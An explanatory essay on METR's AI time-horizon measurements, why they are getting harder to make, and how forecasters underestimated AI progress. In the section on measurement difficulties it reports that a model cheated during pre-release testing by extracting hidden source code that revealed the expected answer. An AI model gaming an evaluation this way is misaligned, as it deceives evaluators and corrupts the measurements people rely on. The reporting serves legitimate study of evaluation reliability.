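Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March, using research tasks from RE-Bench, a larger set of software tasks called HCAST, and 66 new short tasks. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years.

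In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing tests that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

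Models are also improving at some tasks that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

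METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart.

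Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains why the interval was so wide. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks left, a few results could change the estimate a lot. METR had also estimated, rather than measured, how long many of the long tasks take people.

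Measuring how long the tasks take people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Most of the human times in the November update are still estimates.

Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

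Very long tasks may also stop posing a distinct difficulty. Cotra points out that a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and hand work to each other, they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could take two months.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds a further problem with the scale. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the fast growth since early 2025, because the best models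 had already passed 30 minutes by then.

### Do errors in the human times change the trend?

If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far this holds. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. The reanalysis accounted for uncertainty in those averages, for people who failed, and for tasks that nobody completed.

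The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less reliable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts a forecast by about four months.

The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the errors would then differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

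In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes a broader version of this objection. METR found people to do the tasks mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, although it also offered bonuses for speed. These people often lacked experience with the particular kind of task. METR's engineers finished some issues from its own software 5 to 18 times as fast as the people it had recruited. Witkin argues that experts might reduce the time taken on long tasks much more than on short ones.

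METR's trend would be too steep if its task times exceed an expert's by a larger factor on longer tasks. Suppose they are twice as long as an expert's on 15-minute tasks and eight times as long on eight-hour tasks. An increase in the time horizon from 15 minutes to eight hours would count as five doublings. In expert time, the increase would be from 7.5 minutes to one hour, which is three doublings. If that took 18 months, the doubling time would be 6 months instead of 3.6.

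The objection is a good reason to doubt that an expert who knew the code would take 27 hours to do the same work. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the graph. Newer models complete tasks that older ones could not, and even in this example the horizon grows fourfold in a year.

### What forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 and later scored its short-term questions. Across four questions about AI, superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One question was whether an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. An AI achieved it in July 2025.

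In a survey, 421 people who follow AI closely made much better forecasts for a single year ahead. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
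| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was on Cybench, the hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

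The forecasters also underestimated the risk from biological and chemical weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating of this risk would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. They made these underestimates even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

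In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra called the prediction much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is much closer to the original forecast. But METR had changed the tasks by then, so this doesn't show which forecast was better.

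By August, Cotra had also reviewed ten predictions about specific achievements. Progress was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics, slightly ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in video and practical organising. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but none had planned a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra thought the achievements were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, though the list favoured tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

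Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including Todd's own.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
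| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because problems that need new ideas might be much harder for AI than hard problems with known answers.

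### Forecasts that held up or ran ahead of events

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Models can improve quickly on tests for years before businesses reorganise their work around them. Someone who inferred economic effects directly from FrontierMath scores would have greatly overestimated them.

Some forecasts of the technology were also too fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very rapid progress that year, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress was faster than before, but there were no very large jumps. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

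The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI rapidly taking over its own development. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 80%, an event the scenario places 20 months after its start would happen after 25 months. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

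The scenario may also have been too cautious about research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the scenario.

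### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections from METR's data greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam, an author and investor, compared the projections with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal gives the real horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which puts the projections at about nine hours and six hours.

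Those longer horizons are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. Naam converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, into a METR horizon. An error in that conversion would change the ratios.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports Naam's general point by describing agents' performance on research work as uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models.

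A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. This can be consistent with Naam's 16 minutes, because with the illustrative β of 0.6, a model with a three-hour horizon at 50% has an 18-minute horizon at 80%. Naam's OpenAI figure is therefore plausible, but the choice of 80% makes the gap look larger. METR's 27 hours is still about nine times as long as three hours, although the tasks differ and the models may too. Checking the nine-minute figure in the same way would require Google's success rates on longer tasks.

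Part of the gap is probably a real difference in ability. Real work often has unclear goals and changing conditions, while METR's tasks mostly do not. Witkin notes that in METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

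Differences in whose task times were used may explain another part of the gap. If OpenAI's figures are for staff who know the code and METR's are for people who don't, the same task could count as one hour in OpenAI's data and 5 to 18 hours in METR's. That would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to a two- to sevenfold one.

Critics have also told Naam that some of the real tasks may be impossible, which would greatly lower the 80% horizon. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a three-hour 50% horizon on the possible tasks and the same β, its 80% horizon falls from 18 minutes to about six. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, a model has to complete all the others to reach 80%.

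Naam also argues that between June and October, OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than projected. That would matter more than a constant gap, because the projected growth rate would be wrong. But the data cover only four months at one company, and the mix of work staff give to agents can change as they learn what the agents do well. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

The comparison is a strong reason not to use METR's horizons to predict when AI will reliably replace staff. It is less reassuring about hackers who can try many times and easily tell when an attack has worked, because they don't need 80% reliability.

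### Misjudged models and misjudged progress

Davidson (2026) admits to both errors in *Updates from METR report*. After reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than expected and was also improving faster than expected. Few forecasters say how much each error contributed to their underestimates, but Epoch AI's survey gives enough detail to calculate this for revenue.

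The median forecast for the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as high. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on old data and should have been about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as high. Respondents also underestimated growth. Their median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure, but it grew 4.75-fold from the correct one, which is 1.40 times as much. The two errors multiply to 1.9, and each accounts for about half of the miss.

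In capability forecasts, misjudging the growth rate seems to have caused more of the recorded error. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often made predictions halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. A score that goes from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20% with a similar amount of progress, so a forecast of only another two-point gain would be far too low.

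Forecasters usually start from the published score of the best existing model, so their starting point may look more accurate than it was. If testers later find a better scaffold and use it only on a new model, the whole improvement looks like progress between models. Retesting the old model with the new scaffold would show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold. Suppose a forecaster starts from a measured time horizon of 5 hours and predicts 10 hours in six months, but a new model then reaches 30 hours with the new scaffold. If the old model reaches 7.5 hours with the same scaffold, the forecaster underestimated the starting point by a factor of 1.5 and growth by a factor of 2.

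A forecaster who corrects for past underestimates can also end up overestimating progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models on checkable answers. The faster pace may not extend to other work, and it may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning. METR's November update shows no slowdown yet.

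### What late warning costs

An institution loses time it needs to prepare if it relies on a forecast that predicts progress too late. Suppose an agency needs 18 months to hire specialists, build tests and write rules before horizons reach 160 hours. If horizons are 5 hours now and double every 3.6 months, they will reach 160 hours in 18 months, so the agency has to start at once. If the agency believes the doubling time is 7 months, it expects to have 35 months and may wait 17 before starting. Horizons would then reach 160 hours after it had done one month of work.

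Tests can also become outdated while people are still building them. Timing people on 50 new tasks would take 3,200 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for ten specialists. At the current rate, horizons would grow by about 40% in that time.

Preparing too early also has drawbacks. If the doubling time is really 7 months and the agency starts at once, it will finish 17 months before it needs to. Its rules may suit models that are no longer in use, and politicians may be less willing to fund it after a danger does not appear when predicted. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a catastrophic risk, but they would be hard to justify for a minor one.

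The agency could instead start when models reach a certain time horizon, so that it doesn't have to guess the date. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it should start when horizons reach 5 hours, because the remaining five doublings will take 18 months. With a 7-month doubling time, it could wait until about 27 hours. If its tests are weak and capture only half of the true horizon, it will measure 5 hours when models have already reached 10, and will start 3.6 months late. To avoid that, it would have to start when it measures 2.5 hours.
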